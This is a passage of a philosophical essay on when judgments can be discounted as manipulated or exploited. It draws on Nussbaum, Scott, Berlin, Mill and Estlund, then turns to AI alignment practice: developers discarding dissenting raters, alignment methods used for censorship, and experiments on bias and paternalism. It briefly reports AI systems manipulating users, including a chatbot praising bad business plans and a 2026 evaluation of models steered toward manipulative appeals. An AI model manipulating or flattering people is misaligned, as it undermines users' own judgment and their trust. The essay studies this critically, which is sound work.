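Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to Indian women in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One woman, whose alcoholic husband beat her, had no sense that he was wronging her. Another did heavy work at a brick kiln that never promoted women or taught them the skills it taught men, and she thought this normal. Nussbaum concludes that a woman's endorsement of modesty and self-denial should not be treated as decisive when she has no property, no schooling and no legal way out of a marriage. She also describes women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh whose members quickly stopped admiring traditions of deference.

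Unlike Elster, Nussbaum judges a preference largely by its content. She argues that certain capabilities, such as bodily health and being able to take part in the world outside the home, matter in any human life, and that people from very different cultures could agree on a list. Her standard can be applied without knowing how a woman came to accept her situation, but it depends on the list being right. Nussbaum asks governments to give people these capabilities but leave them free not to use them, so a woman who has the right to work outside the home can still stay in. This protects her choice, although someone else has already decided that her former contentment was a poor guide to policy.

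### What the poor said when the rich had gone

The political scientist James C. Scott thought that scholars had been too quick to believe in this contentment. In the late 1970s he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, which he called Sedaka in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Growing two crops a year had enriched the larger farmers, and combine harvesters had then taken away much of the work that poorer villagers depended on. The poor were mostly polite in front of the landowners, but among themselves they complained that the rich were stingy, and they called one landowner Haji Broom because he had swept up so much land. Some of the women who planted rice tried to boycott farmers who had hired the machines, but they avoided announcing it and let it seem that they were busy elsewhere.

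A visitor who saw only the encounters with landowners would have reported that the poor accepted their place. Scott generalised the point in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), using material on slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons. He distinguished the public transcript, which is how subordinates talk and act in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript they share among themselves. Subordinates keep up the public version to stay safe, and rulers keep it up because they like to see proof that everyone accepts their rule. Most historical records come from the public side, so historians who rely on them will keep concluding that subordinates consented.

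Scott rejected both a thick theory of false consciousness, in which the oppressed believe in the values that justify their position, and a thin one, in which they merely think their position is inevitable. He pointed out that slaves and peasants imagined their masters' downfall and revolted fairly often. These revolts almost always failed, so if the rebels misjudged their situation, they seem to have been too hopeful.

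Lukes gives three good reasons not to apply Scott's conclusion everywhere. First, Scott drew most of his evidence from societies ruled by open force, where people have the most reason to pretend. Where force is milder and inequality harder to see, acceptance may be more sincere. Second, Scott tells researchers to read compliance as a tactic when they have no evidence from behind the scenes, which assumes what is in dispute. Third, pretence and belief can coexist, even in one person. Scott's epigraph is an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to the great lord and silently farts, and Lukes asks about the unwise peasants, whose bows may be sincere.

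Scott's argument is harder to answer than these replies suggest, because it also weakens the evidence from moments when pressure eases. Untouchables who converted to Buddhism when they had the chance may have believed in caste until then, or may have despised it for years. The conversions show that their earlier compliance was a poor guide to what they wanted, but not that anything had distorted their beliefs. To distinguish sincere belief from hidden contempt, we would need to know what the converts said privately beforehand, and even that would be imperfect evidence, since people also perform for their friends.

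A mistaken diagnosis also has different effects in the two cases. If the poor of Sedaka were only pretending to accept the landowners' views, calling them victims of false consciousness wrongly implies that the landowners had persuaded them. It also gives outsiders a reason to enlighten people who needed machines kept out of the fields.

### Who can say what someone's real interests are

Lukes argued in 1974 that people's real interests are those they would choose under "conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular free of the power in question, for instance through democratic participation. The choice is therefore theirs, not that of the person exercising power over them.

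Ted Benton pointed out in 1981 that an outside observer has to work out what people would choose under conditions that may never have existed. The observer must decide how much of the power over them must be removed before their choice counts as free, check that no third party has begun to influence them, and justify picking these conditions over others. If a woman would have had different wishes after a completely different upbringing, it is not clear that those different wishes are hers.

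Lukes gave a more modest answer in 2005. People have many conflicting interests, as when a devout Christian refuses life-saving treatment because she thinks accepting it would damn her. What counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain and on the methods used, and no definitive list of real interests will settle moral disputes. He maintains that any account of this kind of power needs a standpoint outside the views of those subject to it.

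That seems right for explanation, and it makes the idea much less useful for overruling anyone. An economist who studies wages may treat material interests as the real ones, but that choice of method gives her no standing to tell the devout patient what to do. Isaiah Berlin feared that whoever spoke for a person's "real" self would feel free to bully the actual person.

Jost's *Negative Illusions* defines false consciousness as holding false beliefs that go against one's social interest and so help to keep oneself or one's group at a disadvantage. Jost argues that there is considerable psychological evidence for it. But one of his six types is the failure to perceive injustice, which researchers can identify only after deciding what is unjust. An experiment can show that people make excuses for a system that harms them by their own standards, but if they reject the experimenter's standard,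 the result is a disagreement between them and the experimenter about what is unjust.

### Letting the person have a say

Critical theorists in the Frankfurt School tradition saw this problem and proposed that the people diagnosed should decide whether the diagnosis is true. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), Jürgen Habermas modelled this on psychoanalysis, in which an analyst's interpretation remains a hypothesis until the patient recognises himself in it. A theory that a group suffers from false consciousness would likewise need the group's own acceptance, reached through free reflection. Raymond Geuss developed this requirement in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). He asked whether people would give up a belief if they learned how they had come to hold it, and he took the theory to require their fully informed and uncoerced agreement.

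Lukács could define a class's consciousness without consulting anyone in the class, whereas Habermas's theorist has to persuade its members or give up the claim to have enlightened them. How much this limits the theorist depends on whether people must actually accept the diagnosis or merely would accept it in the right conditions. If they must actually accept it, one stubborn landlord or frightened tenant can block a true diagnosis. If it is enough that they would, a theorist who meets refusal can keep saying that the conditions are not yet free. In psychoanalysis a patient's "no" has never been enough to refute the analyst, and a theorist who borrows that model can end up with a self-sealing diagnosis, in which denial counts as further evidence.

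Agreement can mislead too, since groups can talk their members into things. Haslanger defends consciousness raising as a way for people to gain a critical view of their own society, but she says that some practices that appear to raise consciousness are not warranted. She also argues that adding testimony from more kinds of people, taken at face value, is not enough. If neither agreement nor disagreement can be taken at face value, someone has to judge which answers to trust, and the theorist is usually the one running the discussion.

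Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers more practical guidance for people who run development programmes and meet women who seem to accept deprivation. Khader asks them to suspect that a preference is adaptive when it conflicts with a woman's basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and they think she would probably revise it given better conditions and a chance to reflect. The suspicion is a reason to talk with her, and she may show them that they were wrong.

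Khader does not think such women generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may value her health as much as anyone and still judge that she can't risk losing their goodwill. She has made a trade-off in bad circumstances, so lecturing her about self-respect is useless, while an income of her own might change what she does within a month. The women in Sedaka who gave other work as an excuse would also fit this description. Asking people can bring out such reasons, which would not appear in Nussbaum's list or in a record of public behaviour.

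Khader's method still leaves room for dismissal. The programme's staff decide which wishes look suspicious, and they rarely investigate the preferences of the comfortable, including their own. The third condition is a prediction about what a woman would want in a life she hasn't had. If she hears the staff out and still disagrees, they can keep believing the prediction, and the method relies on their willingness to drop it. The staff may also control a loan or job she needs, which gives her a reason to agree with whatever they seem to think of her preferences. They would then be as badly placed as Scott's landowners to know whether she meant it.

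## The case that the diagnosis becomes a licence to overrule

The programme staff Khader describes could keep predicting what a woman would want if her life were better, whatever she told them. The arguments against diagnosing exploited judgment mostly concern what people with power do with such a prediction.

### Speaking for someone's real self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described one route from the prediction to coercion in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), his inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford. He distinguished negative liberty, the area in which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, the wish to be one's own master. The wish sounds harmless, but Berlin thought people had reasoned from it to a defence of tyranny in small steps:

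1. People sometimes feel that one part of them controls another, as when someone resists a craving. They call the controlling part reason, or their better self.
2. They come to regard that part as the "real" self, and everything else as impulses that need discipline.
3. Someone else claims to know what the real self wants, because it wants whatever is rational or good. He may add that the real self is something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a class or a church.
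4. What the person says and does then stops counting as a sign of what he wants. If he objects, only his lower self is objecting.
5. Forcing him therefore carries out his own will, and he is free while it happens.

Berlin thought it was sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. He called the further claim that they had already chosen the goal a "monstrous impersonation". That claim lets an official override people without having to show that the benefit is worth it, which they could dispute. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, Berlin allowed that people may need security or peace whether or not they want them, but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

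A diagnosis of exploited judgment can supply the third step. "She would have voted differently if nobody had manipulated her" describes a hypothetical voter, and an official who counts the hypothetical vote in place of the one she cast makes the substitution Berlin objected to. Good evidence of manipulation doesn't remove the problem. Lyu and colleagues' experiment with two moral chatbots measured how far each moved people on average, but it couldn't establish what any one participant would have thought without the chatbot.

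Accepting one of Berlin's steps doesn't commit a person to the next. A gambler who asks a casino to turn him away in future also divides himself in two, but a casino that complies is doing what he asked. The danger starts when someone else decides which self is the real one. Berlin conceded that a tyrant could do the same with negative liberty, by protecting only the "real" man from interference. His claim that positive liberty has lent itself to this more easily rests on history. He mentions the philosopher T. H. Green, who in 1881 defined true freedom as everyone's power to make the best of themselves. Berlin considered Green a genuine liberal, but pointed out that on this definition a man whom the state keeps from a mere pleasure has lost nothing that matters.

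### When people think the truth is obvious

In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* (1960), the philosopher of science Karl Popper traced the urge to diagnose other people's errors to the doctrine that truth is manifest, meaning that anyone who sees the truth uncovered will recognise it. Francis Bacon thought nature was an open book that only a prejudiced mind could misread. René Descartes thought God would not deceive us about what we see clearly and distinctly.

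If the truth were plain to any honest person who looked, knowledge would need no explanation, but error would. Anyone who denied the truth would have to be refusing to look, or something must have corrupted his mind, and the next task would be to find out who was responsible. Popper called this the conspiracy theory of ignorance. He found it among Protestants who blamed the Roman Church, eighteenth-century writers who blamed priests, and Marxists who blamed the capitalist press. John Milton's faith that truth wins any free and open contest leads to the same kind of explanation, because whenever truth loses, his followers have to conclude that the contest was not free.

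Popper thought the doctrine that truth is plain to see bred fanatics, who believe that only wicked people could deny it. It could also produce authoritarians, because people disagree about what is obvious, so someone has to announce it and may learn to do so "arbitrarily and cynically". He also credited the doctrine with encouraging people to think for themselves and to fight censorship. He allowed that there might sometimes be a grain of truth in the theory that people conspire to keep others in error, but his own explanation was simpler. Truth is hard to find and easy to lose, and false beliefs, in medicine for example, have survived for thousands of years whether or not anyone conspired to protect them.

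Wei Dai worries about exploited judgment because he thinks moral questions are hard. But the harder a question is, the more honest disagreement we should expect, and the weaker any one disagreement is as evidence of exploitation. Even when answers can be checked, people often get them wrong without being tricked, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did.

### Explaining an error before finding it

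C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to a related habit, that of assuming people are wrong and explaining how they came to be so instead of refuting them. In a 1940s essay later collected in *God in the Dock*, he invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that there is no need to refute people. Lewis accused Freudians of Bulverism for attributing admiration of Elizabeth I to a mother complex, and Marxists for attributing a love of freedom to class interest.

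C. S. Lewis asked Freudians and Marxists whether psychological and economic influences taint all thinking or only some. If they taint all of it, they taint Freud's and Marx's as well. If they taint only some, we need a way to tell which, and it isn't enough to notice that a belief suits the believer. If a man thinks he has a large balance at the bank, studying his wishes will never reveal whether he is right, so someone has to check his sums. If the sums are correct, his psychology is irrelevant. If they are wrong, it may help explain the mistake.

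Lewis also noticed that anyone can dismiss a belief by pointing to the motives behind it. An unbeliever may say that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise the poor a reward in heaven, and a believer can answer that modern people have every reason to hope there is no judgment after death. Both may be right about the motives, but neither has given a reason to think that Christianity is true or false.

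Winsberg, in *Misinformation Mistakes*, finds the same habit in recent work on misinformation. Reviewing a book by the philosopher Paul Thagard, he says that Thagard often argues that only sloppy, motivated reasoning could lead anyone to doubt a claim, and that he gets some of the supporting facts wrong. For instance, Thagard wrote that clinical trials had found Covid-19 vaccines effective at reducing the severity of the disease and at preventing its spread. Winsberg replies that the trials showed reduced severity but did not show that the vaccines prevented spread. He accepts calling some claims false, such as the claim that the measles vaccine has saved no lives, but objects to treating doubts about uncertain claims as the same kind of error. His evidence is one book, which he believes is typical of the field.

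Lewis's rule, that you must show a person is wrong before you explain why, works well for triangles and bank balances. But the trolley problem has no sums to check, so if we applied the rule strictly there, nobody could ever raise the possibility of exploitation. In the same essay, Lewis separated the causes of a belief from the reasons for it, and held that a belief is worthless if causes alone account for it. On that view we may distrust a belief without first showing that it is false, as long as we have evidence that causes account for all of it.

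### When a denial counts as evidence

Bulverism is harder to answer when the diagnosis is self-sealing, meaning that the diagnoser treats the person's protest as evidence for it. A campaigner tells a voter that propaganda has fooled her. She denies it, and he replies that a fooled person would say exactly that. Popper had a similar complaint about psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he came to think that its pioneers had stated their theories in a form "amenable only to confirmation", while Einstein's theory could have failed a test.

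The campaigner is probably right that fooled people usually deny it, but this does not help him. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of verdicts are exploited. The people who gave those verdicts deny it 90% of the time, and everyone else denies it 95% of the time. Among 1,000 people:

| | Deny it | Admit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not exploited | 760 | 40 | 800 |
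| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Of the 940 people who deny the charge, 180 gave exploited verdicts, so a denial lowers the probability that a verdict was exploited slightly, from 20% to about 19%. A denial would raise the probability only if exploited people denied the charge more often than others do. Even if they denied it 99% of the time, the probability would rise only to about 21%, because nearly everyone denies such a charge.

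Of the 60 who admit it, 20 gave exploited verdicts, so an admission raises the probability of exploitation from 20% to 33%. The original 20% is the average of the probabilities after a denial and after an admission, weighted by how often each answer occurs: 0.94 × 19.1% + 0.06 × 33.3% = 20%. So if one answer raises the probability, the other must lower it. Someone who thinks a denial supports his diagnosis must therefore accept that an admission would count against it, which hardly anyone who argues this way would do.

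The details of a denial can be informative. If 30% of exploited people answered with the same memorised phrases, and only 1% of others did, hearing those phrases would raise the probability that someone is exploited from 20% to about 88%. But the campaigner would have to learn those rates from people whose exploitation he had established in some other way.

### What the hypnotist changes

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of deciding whether a belief is true by looking at where it came from. Popper thought people were tempted to make it because the meaning of a word depends on its history. The truth of a factual statement doesn't depend on its history, since the statement may have been false when someone first made it.

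Still, people who defend diagnoses of exploitation have a good reply. Suppose a man is certain that his neighbour stole his bicycle, then watches a recording of a hypnotist planting that belief in him. He should stop being certain, even though nobody has shown that the neighbour is innocent.

The man's doubt is reasonable because the recording shows that the hypnotist planted his belief in the theft, and people can accept that evidence whatever they think of the neighbour. The hypnotist would have planted the belief whether or not it was true, so the man's certainty is no evidence that the neighbour took the bicycle. He also has no other grounds for the belief. If he had seen the bicycle in the neighbour's shed, he could still rely on that. He does not conclude that the neighbour is innocent.

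This differs from telling a woman that she opposes euthanasia only because her priest taught her to. He may well have caused her belief, but he also gave her reasons, and she can still state and defend them after admitting where she got them. Her critic's opinion has a history too. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Mill meant this to make people less sure of their own opinions. Someone who uses it only against an opponent has to explain why his own upbringing doesn't cast the same doubt on his views.

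AI systems can resemble either the hypnotist or the priest. If a chatbot praises bad business plans as warmly as good ones, a user who finds this out should disregard the praise. ChatGPT opposed every answer participants gave to the trolley problem, so its disagreement was no evidence against any of them, but participants could still examine its arguments and might find a good one.

### Being right and being in charge

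Suppose that a diagnosis is correct and the evidence for it is good. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that this still doesn't settle who should decide. He was writing about rule by experts, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his view, sets out the argument he opposes in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
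4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats reject the claim that there are true answers, or the claim that only a few people know them. Estlund instead rejects the inference that people who know the answers are entitled to rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we could find out whether Catholics had the right to rule everyone else by deciding whether Catholicism was true, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, they could decide that themselves. The same objection applies to rule by economists.

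Discounting a judgment is likewise different from overriding it. If an investigator shows that a forged recording won a candidate 1,000 votes, there is reason to doubt that those votes express what the voters wanted, but the investigator is not entitled to cast new votes on their behalf.

Estlund also doubted the experts, because educated people may share other characteristics that narrow their moral vision. Caplan's research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund thought a reasonable person could still worry about influences that nobody had yet learned to control for. A panel of experts on manipulation would raise the same worry, particularly if most of its members shared one political outlook.

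Estlund's own view is that expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. "Reasonable" here means neither crazy nor vicious, and many of these views will be wrong. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's condition came close to a circular defence of democracy.

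Caplan has a point, since majority rule also needs a justification and some reasonable people reject it. Estlund also leaves what counts as reasonable for later work, and anyone who could classify exploited views as unreasonable could exclude the people who object to the diagnosis. Estlund's argument concerns laws that a state enforces, so it applies less directly to companies. A developer that ignores some of its users' ratings isn't forcing anyone to obey, and a dissatisfied user can often go elsewhere.

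### Letting other people answer back

Even a company needs some way to find out whether its diagnoses are correct, so Mill's argument against suppressing opinions applies to it. People who want to suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false may be mistaken. If they refuse to let others hear it, they treat their own certainty as absolute and decide the question for everybody else. Mill calls this an assumption of infallibility, and he has no objection to people merely feeling sure.

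Mill then considers the objection that governments raise taxes and go to war on fallible judgment, and nobody thinks they should do nothing instead, so they should also be free to suppress opinions they judge harmful. He answers that we are entitled to act on a belief because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded. Someone who suppresses the objections removes what entitled him to be confident. Mill gives the same answer to those who would suppress an opinion as dangerous, whether or not it is false, because people can also dispute whether it is dangerous and need to hear both sides.

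Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any question that is not self-evident, but he trusted people's ability to correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. One of his examples of suppression is the trial of Socrates, whom an Athenian court condemned partly for corrupting the young, which in effect meant spoiling their judgment. Mill believed that the court had honestly found him guilty.

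Discounting someone's judgment is milder than silencing them, since they can still speak, but it can remove the same check. Suppose 70 of 100 raters approve of a chatbot's answer, and the developer drops the 30 who object because it takes their objection as a sign that someone has manipulated them. The remaining raters all approve, but their agreement is no evidence that the developer was right, because dropping everyone who objects would produce unanimity whatever the quality of the answer.

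Mill's argument is weakest in its reliance on discussion. If an AI system could produce arguments that were wrong and almost irresistible, as Wei Dai fears, more discussion with it might make people's errors worse. That would be a reason to restrict what the system says to people, or to bring in other people and systems to argue with it, but not to ignore the people who disagree with the developer.

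### Removing disagreement from AI systems

Developers already discard much disagreement without claiming that anyone was manipulated. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) call the result perspectival homogenization, which occurs when some part of a system's design, evaluation or alignment shuts out relevant disagreement or weakens its influence.

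Fazelpour and Fleisher's main example is hate speech. Several people label each post, and developers commonly keep the majority's label. If seven people see nothing wrong with a post and three recognise a coded insult to a group they belong to, the dataset will record the post as harmless, even though those three may have been the only ones who understood it. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research on systems that disproportionately labelled posts in African American English as toxic, and on others that failed to classify homophobic posts as hate speech. Developers also tend to publish only the final labels, so later users of the data can't see that anyone disagreed.

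Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement improves accuracy in complex factual tasks as well as in moral or political ones, so even a developer who cares only about getting the right answer has reason not to discard it. However, they defend only relevant disagreement, and a developer who wants to ignore certain raters can call their disagreement irrelevant. They also reject the idea that belonging to a marginalised group is enough to give someone the knowledge that members of the group often have. Their proposal to collect the reasons behind people's labels, as well as the labels themselves, would make it harder to dismiss people unfairly, because others could assess those reasons, as they can assess the reasons of the woman who opposes euthanasia.

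Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, worry about people who remove disagreement on purpose. They argue that the techniques for making a model refuse to explain bomb-making will also make it refuse to discuss a massacre, because those techniques work for whatever aims the developer chooses. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, train it on selected preferences, or give it hidden instructions when it is in use. During training, a company can steer a model's politics by choosing sympathetic raters and briefing them carefully. It could also do so by discarding raters as "exploited" whenever they disagreed with it.

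Ball and Hackemann's clearest evidence comes from China. Its internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence.

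These examples show that powerful people use alignment methods to control opinion. They are weaker evidence that those people will justify doing so by calling judgments exploited, because Musk simply said that he disagreed, and the Chinese rules openly protect the party's values. But Ball and Hackemann suggest that a government could stretch a legal category such as "harmful content" to cover dissent, perhaps in the name of national security. A ban on manipulative content could be stretched in the same way.

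Ball and Hackemann recognise that every form of alignment suppresses or changes something, so they need to define misuse. They limit it to uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them. An outsider with no opinion on the subject of a decision can still check whether users are able to see and challenge it. Human rights are harder to apply, as Ball and Hackemann accept, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They consider alignment research necessary, and they want better audits, public education and several competing models, so that a user who suspects one company of hiding a legitimate view can put the same question to another company's model.

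## Do diagnoses of manipulation follow the evidence or the diagnoser's own views?

A developer that drops raters on the grounds that they were manipulated may be cleaning up its data or getting rid of its critics. How often each happens is a factual question, and the two camps expect different answers. If people usually diagnose manipulation by looking at how someone reached a verdict, they will sometimes discount a judgment wrongly, but more careful work would reduce these errors. The diagnosis mostly reflects disagreement if people usually make it because they dislike the verdict. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this in experiments. Courts have dealt with the problem for longer, in disputes over religious converts and wills, where nobody could check whether the convert's faith or the dead person's choice was right.

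### Who counts as biased

Twenty-four psychology students at Stanford read descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The researchers called each one an "effect" or "tendency" to avoid the insulting word "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they showed each tendency and how strongly the average American did. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports mean ratings of 5.31 for the students themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

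Stanford students may really be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, and only four of the eight biases showed a significant difference. But a real difference in bias is a less likely explanation for this smaller gap, because if everyone in a class rated themselves and their classmates accurately, the two averages would match. The students did not rate themselves more favourably on procrastinating, fearing public speaking or underestimating how long work would take, probably because people eventually notice these failings in themselves. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave similar results.

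The samples were small, but the main finding has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after publicly registering their plans. The gap in perceived bias between self and others was about one standard deviation. Unlike the Stanford students, the new participants also rated themselves better than others on everyday failings, though by a smaller margin. *Bias in bias recognition* found that people think existing opinions sway others more than themselves, regardless of age, gender, ethnicity or education.

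People's suspicion of others falls more heavily on those who disagree with them, which makes it more damaging than if it fell evenly on everyone. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004) that we see other people as more prone to bias merely because their judgments differ from ours. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin found that the more strongly people thought someone disagreed with them, the more biased they took that person to be.

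Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two reasons besides vanity why people see more bias in others than in themselves. People look inward for signs of their own bias and find few, because bias mostly works without their noticing. They are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who sees things differently must be mistaken.

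The surveys measured how much bias of any kind people see in others, but did not establish whether the people under suspicion were more biased. Evidence about the charge of manipulation itself has to come from experiments that keep the method of influence the same and change only its purpose.

### The same nudge in a different cause

Nudges are small changes to the way officials or companies present a choice, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. They steer people without banning anything or changing the costs much. When David Cameron's relatively conservative government adopted nudges in Britain, a Guardian headline warned that the state would control people's minds. When Barack Obama's administration did the same in the United States, a commentator on Fox News called it propaganda and mind control.

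Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether such complaints depend on the politics of a policy's aim. They described five nudges to 462 American adults and randomly paired each nudge with an example. One participant might read that telling people what others do can get more of the poor to claim food assistance, while another might read that the same technique can get more of the rich to claim tax breaks. The researchers told participants to set the example aside and rate the technique as a general approach to policy, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

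Participants' ratings of a technique varied with the politics of the example used to illustrate it. Those who called themselves very liberal rated a technique 0.62 standard deviations more favourably when it came with a liberal example than with a conservative one. Very conservative participants rated it 0.26 standard deviations more favourably with the conservative example. In a second study, 355 people read about a real pension law that both the Bush and the Obama administrations had enforced, and the researchers varied which president they mentioned. Very liberal and very conservative participants each favoured automatic enrolment more when the president mentioned was from their own side, by 0.51 and 0.60 standard deviations respectively.

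Experienced government officials showed the bias too. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the estimated bias was 0.73 standard deviations for the very liberal and 0.85 for the very conservative. The estimate was larger still among 48 city mayors, but it fell short of conventional statistical significance. The pension law result was borderline and weakened when the researchers put back 73 people who had already heard of the law. The first study is the strongest. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of it, but other researchers have repeatedly found that people accept or reject a nudge according to its purpose.

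The researchers also described the nudges to some participants without giving an example or mentioning a president. Liberals and conservatives then rated the techniques alike. People with libertarian views did object to nudges in general, apparently on principle. But when the description included an example, people's opinion of the example's aim predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their libertarianism did.

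A critic could reasonably argue that a nudge's purpose affects whether it is ethical, since it is worse to steer people towards something bad. But purpose doesn't affect whether a nudge is manipulative, at least on definitions that concern how the influence operates, because automatic enrolment works in the same way whatever people are joining. Tannenbaum and colleagues merged all the ratings into one score, though, so their headline figures don't show how much the "manipulative" rating alone changed.

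Democrats and Republicans likewise each think that online political advertisements aimed at selected voters sway the other side's supporters more than their own, according to *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people’s support for the regulation*, an American study. The more strongly people believed this, the more regulation they wanted. The researchers then told some participants, truthfully, that the Republican party had benefited more from targeted advertising in the 2016 presidential election. Republicans who learned this wanted less regulation than Republicans who didn't, although it gave them no reason to think the advertisements were less manipulative.

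People also pay attention to method. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* found that people see an influence as less "undue" when it engages someone's reasoning than when it bypasses it. This held for nudges towards healthy eating and for advice about voting. Earlier studies found that people prefer open nudges to hidden ones because they consider them less manipulative. So people's diagnoses seem to depend both on how an influence works and on whether they like where it leads, and the second factor can be strong enough to divide people who would otherwise agree.

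Even a diagnosis that follows a consistent method may not show whether manipulation affected someone's judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to look for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in an AI system's conversations with people about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the system's responses when the researchers explicitly steered it towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. But the correlations between particular cues and changes in people's beliefs were mixed. A rule that discounted every verdict given after an appeal to fear would treat all sides alike, but it might discount many verdicts that the appeal had not affected.

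### Choosing on other people's behalf

A diagnosis does more harm when the person who makes it can also override someone. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people in Cologne each decide which of three payment options a later participant could choose. A typical set offered €15 in six months and nothing today, €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months. The deciders gained nothing from their decisions. They could also send advice instead of removing options, so they could warn against impatience without restricting anyone's choice.

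The choice architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% never removed anything. When they did remove options, they said in 65% of their answers that the other person was better off for it. Their comments included "I wanted to protect him from himself."

People might restrict others' choices to save them from a mistake they make themselves, as when a smoker who wishes she could stop supports a ban on cigarettes. If choice architects reasoned like this, the least patient of them would impose the most patience. If they instead thought others should share their preferences, the most patient would impose the most patience, and this was the pattern that appeared. Among those who ever intervened, the most patient fifth let others take about €1 less today than the least patient fifth did, when the most anyone could take today was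 between €4 and €6. The pattern extended to real policies, since people who drank little were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

The choice architects also misjudged the people they were protecting, whom they expected to be as patient or impatient as themselves. Patient architects therefore thought that strict limits would affect few people. In the most patient quarter of those who intervened, 29.5% underestimated how many people their limits would bind, compared with 9.0% in the least patient quarter.

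Choice architects did respond to evidence, however. They imposed more patience on a recipient who described himself as impatient and unhappy about it than on one who described himself as impatient and content. In Grossmann's *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), choice architects decided whether someone else could choose between a lottery and a safe sum. Interventions fell by more than 60% when the chooser fully understood the odds, as we would expect if people intervene because of the chooser's ignorance and not because of the choice itself.

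The architects who still intervened gave their own tastes about as much weight as the chooser's, even when Grossmann told them what the chooser wanted. They also favoured caution for its own sake. When architect and chooser both preferred the safe sum, the architect imposed it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed it only 52.2% of the time. Someone who intervenes can therefore go against their own preference and still follow a shared idea of what is respectable, as when a family agrees that an elderly father's money ought to stay in the family.

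Khader's programme staff and Lukes's early theory of real interests both relied on the claim that someone would choose differently in better conditions. Another experiment, in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), bears on this claim. Choice architects could cap the risk that others took in a game and could also make them wait before deciding. The architects believed that people with more time would take less risk on average, which would bring them closer to what the architects considered ideal. Such a prediction may be right, and anyone can test it for a game with money at stake, unlike in Khader's and Lukes's cases.

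### Thinking that other people are gullible

Public fear of misinformation involves a diagnosis that people in general are gullible. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States how well they, their friends and family, and "people in general" could spot false news. On a scale from 1 to 7, British participants on average gave themselves 5.14, their friends and family 4.18 and people in general 3.47. The American figures were almost the same. In all, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were.

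Of everything the researchers measured, this gap best predicted how dangerous people thought misinformation was, ahead of distrust of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. People's opinion of strangers mattered most, and their opinion of friends and family made no significant difference. In a second pair of surveys, people who worried more about misinformation were also more willing to share alarming headlines about it. The correlations were modest, at 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, and correlation cannot show that a low opinion of strangers causes the worry.

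Altay and Acerbi say their result does not necessarily mean participants were biased, because some people who think they are better than average at spotting falsehoods are right. But they think participants' opinion of others was too low. In surveys, people are good at identifying fake news on average, and they are better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. Researchers can measure this because they know which headlines are false. They have no comparable way to check whether manipulated voters chose the wrong candidate, as the dispute over Romania's annulled presidential election shows.

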